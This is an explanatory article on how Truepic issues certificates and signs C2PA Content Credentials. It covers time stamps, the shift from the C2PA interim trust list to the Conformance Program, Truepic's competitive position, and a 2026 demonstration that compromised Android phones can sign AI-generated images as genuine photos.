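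## How does Truepic sign Content Credentials, and who vouches for its signatures?

Truepic sells signing as a service. It checks what a customer plans to sign, issues a certificate, supplies the signing software and adds a time stamp. The signature is of little use unless other people's software accepts its certificate. Until 2025, acceptance depended on an unofficial list the C2PA kept, and Truepic advertised that its certificate authority was accepted. The C2PA now assesses products through a formal program, and larger certificate authorities compete to issue the certificates. In February 2026, one of them, SSL.com, named Truepic as a customer.

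### From application to signature

An insurer that wants its claims app to take signed photos would first apply to Truepic for certificates. Truepic says on an undated sales page, *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates*, that it assesses each implementation to make sure it suits the intended use. It calls this vetting rigorous but gives no criteria there.

After approval, the insurer builds Truepic's Lens software into its app. According to Truepic's *Ensure authenticity from the moment of capture*, Lens checks that each phone is correctly configured and has not been tampered with, then authorises it to sign. Lens also replaces the phone's native camera with its own, in line with Truepic's Controlled Capture method. Only a phone manufacturer can put Truepic's software into the native camera.

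The private key stays in a hardware-backed store on the phone, which makes the key harder to steal. Customers that sign files on servers can instead use a key service from Microsoft or Amazon, according to Truepic's *Sign Content Credentials at scale*.

Lens replaces the key and certificate every day. Truepic says this protects privacy, presumably because anyone could otherwise group a person's photos by their shared certificate. Daily replacement also limits the damage from a stolen key, because a company could cancel only the certificate one phone used on one day. If the company had signed everything with one key for three years, cancelling its certificate could cast doubt on all those pictures.

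When the claimant takes a photo, Lens creates the manifest and signs it on the phone, even without an internet connection. Truepic offers a command-line program that signs files produced by a server, such as AI-generated images. Approved customers can also use their certificates with open-source tools or their own software.

### What the time stamp adds

Certificates expire, but a photo may matter for years. The signing software can therefore send a hash to a *time-stamping authority*, which returns a signed record of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this to what a notary does. Truepic runs such an authority and includes the service with its products.

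Say the insurer's certificate expires on 31 December 2025. The app signs a photo of a dented car on 10 December, and an expert checks the file on 1 March 2027.

- **With a time stamp**, the expert's software can confirm that the signature existed on 10 December, three weeks before the certificate expired. The signature still counts.
- **Without one**, the software finds a certificate that expired 14 months ago and cannot tell when the app signed the photo. The date in the manifest doesn't settle it, because whoever holds the key can write any date there. Someone who stole the key in 2026 could sign a fake and date it 10 December 2025.

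The thief could not get a matching time stamp, because an honest authority would give the real date. If the issuer later revokes the certificate, a time stamp also shows that the signature came before the revocation. Unfortunately, the same is true of a fake that somebody signed before the theft was discovered.

A time stamp also shows only that the signature existed by a certain time, not when the camera took the picture. An offline phone has to reconnect before it can get one. The April 2026 critique showed that an attacker can replace the time stamp.

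### Where Truepic's signing has been used

Truepic claimed, probably around 2024, that its certificate authority was the "first and only" one built for the C2PA and commercially available to businesses. No independent source confirms this, but Truepic was the IPTC's partner certificate authority when the IPTC (2024) launched its list of verified news publishers on 13 September 2024. The IPTC verified each publisher's identity, and Truepic issued the certificate. The list launched with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, which had taken part in the trials, and the German broadcaster WDR.

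The IPTC later added GlobalSign as a certificate authority and opened the list to other compliant certificates for organisations. The IPTC says this let it add Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By 2 November 2026, it accepted certificates from DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. Truepic was no longer among the named authorities, and the IPTC gives no reason in its policy. Certificates stay on the list after they expire, so readers can still check older news content signed with a Truepic certificate.

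The job Truepic did for publishers has changed too. In 2024, a publisher used its certificate to sign the manifest itself. The IPTC (2026) explains that only approved hardware and software can now sign manifests under the C2PA's rules. The publisher uses a second certificate to sign a statement of its identity, which goes inside the manifest.

Truepic's best-documented hardware partner is Qualcomm. In October 2023, Truepic announced that phones with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip could sign camera photos and AI-generated images inside the chip's protected environment. Qualcomm's *Trust what you see* (2024) confirms that engineers from both companies worked on this daily but, a year after the announcement, still describes getting the technology into flagship phones as Truepic's next step.

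In September 2025, Truepic (2025) announced that Qualcomm would build its signing library into a newer chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Chief executive Jeff McGregor said this would bring Content Credentials to "billions of devices worldwide". That seems very optimistic for one premium chip. The library lets manufacturers and app developers add signing, but they still have to do so, and the announcement names no phone that had. It also leaves out iPhones, for which Apple announced its own signing design, Reference Image, in September 2026, as described by Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*

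Truepic's examples of signing generative AI output are small. Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit* lists a signed deepfake video made with the production studio Revel.ai, more than 30 deepfake videos signed for researchers at the MIT Media Lab, and a demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For the demonstration, Truepic supplied the certificates and signing program, and the company Steg.AI added watermarks. These examples show that Truepic's tools can label AI output, but not that a major image generator relies on them.

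### From the interim list to the Conformance Program

A certificate authority vouches for a signing key, but someone has to decide which authorities to trust. In its early years, the C2PA used an *interim trust list* to decide which signers its Verify website would recognise. Truepic advertised that files signed with its certificates did not trigger the site's warning about untrusted authorities, which implies that Truepic's certificate authority was on the list.

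The earlier list was a weak basis for a public standard. The C2PA (2025) later described it as internally maintained and unofficial. Truepic had a seat on the steering committee of the organisation that kept it.

The replacement is the Conformance Program, which opened on 4 June 2025. It covers certificate authorities and products that create or check Content Credentials. Sherif Hanna, formerly of Truepic and now at Google, co-chairs the task force behind the program, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

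To get a certificate under the new rules, a company goes through these steps:

1. It signs a legal agreement with the C2PA and submits evidence about the product, including how it creates and protects its keys.
2. The program's staff review the application and resolve any questions.
3. If the product passes, the C2PA adds it to a public list and gives the company a conformance letter.
4. The company takes the letter to a certificate authority on the official C2PA trust list. The authority checks the company's identity and issues the certificate.

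The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the first two steps, and SSL.com's guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes the last. The certificate also records one of two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stronger security, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach it.

Under its older service, Truepic both judged whether a customer's implementation was suitable and issued the certificate. The main change for a company like Truepic is that the C2PA now judges the product, so the certificate authority can't approve an unassessed product just because the customer is willing to pay.

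It is less clear how much the assessment proves. The C2PA tells buyers that a pass is "an independent signal" of a product's quality. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a talk given shortly before the program opened, reports that companies in the first phase would declare for themselves that they met the requirements. The organisers chose this because they wanted to start quickly and audits were complicated. Staff do examine the evidence, so a pass is more than a company's promise, but the review is not an outside audit.

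The C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. It accepts no new certificates, but existing ones work until they expire. A file signed while its certificate was valid remains valid under the old rules. However, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, developers of checking software don't have to honour the interim list.

Suppose the certificate used to sign the insurer's photo of the dented car came from an authority that was on the interim list but not the official one. In March 2027, one program might accept the signature and mark it as made under the older system, while another might use only the official list. Using the terms in C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the second program would call the file "valid", meaning intact, but not "trusted", which also requires the signer to be on the official list. The time stamp can't resolve this difference because it shows only when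 the signature existed.

The new program is still small. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. OpenAI says that conformance makes it easier for other platforms to recognise the provenance information on its images, which gives companies a practical reason to join.

### Does Truepic still issue its own certificates?

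SSL.com announced on 22 September 2025 that it had joined the official C2PA Trust List (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*). On 18 February 2026, it named Truepic, Vbrick and Digitality Consulting as customers and said its certificates let them build compliant technology into their products (*SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*).

Truepic appears to buy at least some certificates from SSL.com for use under the new program, though SSL.com did not describe the arrangement in detail. Truepic could still be using its own certificate authority for older products, for private customers who don't need public recognition, or for time stamps.

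Whether Truepic's own authority or any of its products is on the official lists remains unconfirmed. The C2PA's Conformance Explorer is the place to check, since it shows the current lists of products, certificate authorities and time-stamping authorities. The indirect evidence leans towards a smaller role for Truepic:

- In July 2026 the IPTC published a list of seven conformant signing products that newsrooms could build into their systems. It included products from Vbrick and Digitality Consulting, but none from Truepic. The IPTC asked readers to suggest additions, and a phone camera kit such as Lens might not have belonged there anyway.
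- Truepic's *Newsroom* shows seven press releases from February to October 2026. Six concern insurance, lending or warranty claims, and the seventh is about a business award. None announces that a Truepic product has passed the program.

The press releases also suggest that Truepic's business is moving toward checking photos for companies such as insurers and manufacturers. In one of them, Truepic says it authenticated images for more than 100,000 warranty claims in four months at the phone-case maker OtterBox. A company that receives photos through Truepic's own platform can rely on Truepic's checks directly, so it has less need for a signature that other people's software will recognise. The official trust list may therefore matter less to Truepic than to a camera maker.

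### A founder that sells certificates

The C2PA specification has a royalty-free licence, and companies can implement it without joining the C2PA, but each certificate authority sets its own fees for certificates. Truepic helped govern the free standard and also sold a service that people needed to make full use of it.

Truepic compares its paid products to Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a supported commercial version of a free operating system, and uses its status as a C2PA founder in its marketing. The comparison is only partly right, because people who sign Content Credentials need an approved company to vouch for their signatures before they work properly with other people's computers, and people who install a free version of Linux need no such approval.

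That gave Truepic an advantage while few authorities were available, and its seat on the steering committee created an obvious conflict of interest. But there is no public sign that it used the seat to keep competitors out. The official trust list is open to any authority that meets the published policy, and the newcomers are much larger certificate businesses. DigiCert (2025) says it was one of the first on the list and that it supplies both certificates and time stamps. SSL.com claims to be the first publicly trusted authority to offer "production-ready" certificates, although DigiCert had described its own service three months earlier. Such claims are common in this market and depend heavily on the wording.

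Truepic's "first and only" claim is therefore out of date as a general description. It could still be defended narrowly, because DigiCert and SSL.com also issue certificates for websites and other purposes, but that difference would hardly matter to a customer looking for a certificate. Truepic also tells customers that they can avoid "five to six figures" in setup costs by not building their own certificate authority. That argument was stronger when Truepic had fewer competitors. Most customers can now choose between existing authorities, so the relevant comparison is between those authorities' fees, but Truepic doesn't publish its prices.

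Even with competition, who controls trust remains a concern. The World Privacy Forum points out that the C2PA does not aim to judge whether content is trustworthy, yet its system lets certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted. A photographer's honest, intact picture may get a worse result than a large company's if the photographer's software lacks an accepted certificate.

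### The limits of signing at capture

All of these arrangements assume that the phone signs only what its camera recorded. On 25 August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail on Android. Someone who takes full control of a phone can make a camera app's genuine key sign a picture that the camera never took. Buchanan published an AI-generated image with credentials that identified it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera, until Google apparently removed the label.

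This result is serious because the Pixel Camera app has the Conformance Program's highest assurance level. The phone's security hardware kept the key secret but still signed false data. Neither a stricter certificate authority nor a better trust list would have caught the forgery, since the certificate was real and Google's app was on the approved list. Buchanan says that software updates can fix some of the weaknesses, but that most hardware flaws in existing phones cannot be fixed.

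Buchanan's demonstration used Google's app, so it doesn't establish that Truepic's Lens is vulnerable. There is good reason to suspect that Lens could be, because it also relies on checks of the phone's integrity and on keys in the phone's hardware, and Buchanan's argument applies to Android camera apps that depend on such checks. Replacing the key every day would limit how long a stolen key was useful, but a compromised phone could still sign false pictures with that day's key.

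Truepic's work with Qualcomm might offer better protection, depending on how much of the process takes place inside the chip. The 2020 prototype passed the image data itself through protected hardware. Qualcomm's description of the later commercial version emphasises protecting the keys, which alone would not prevent this kind of attack.

Seven weeks after Buchanan published his findings, Ibrahim wrote that authentication at capture "verifies origin, critical metadata and whether an image has been altered". That fairly describes what the technology can do on a phone that nobody has compromised, apart from the gaps in the specification. An insurer or court relying on such a photo also needs to consider who controlled the phone and whether that person had a reason to fake the picture.
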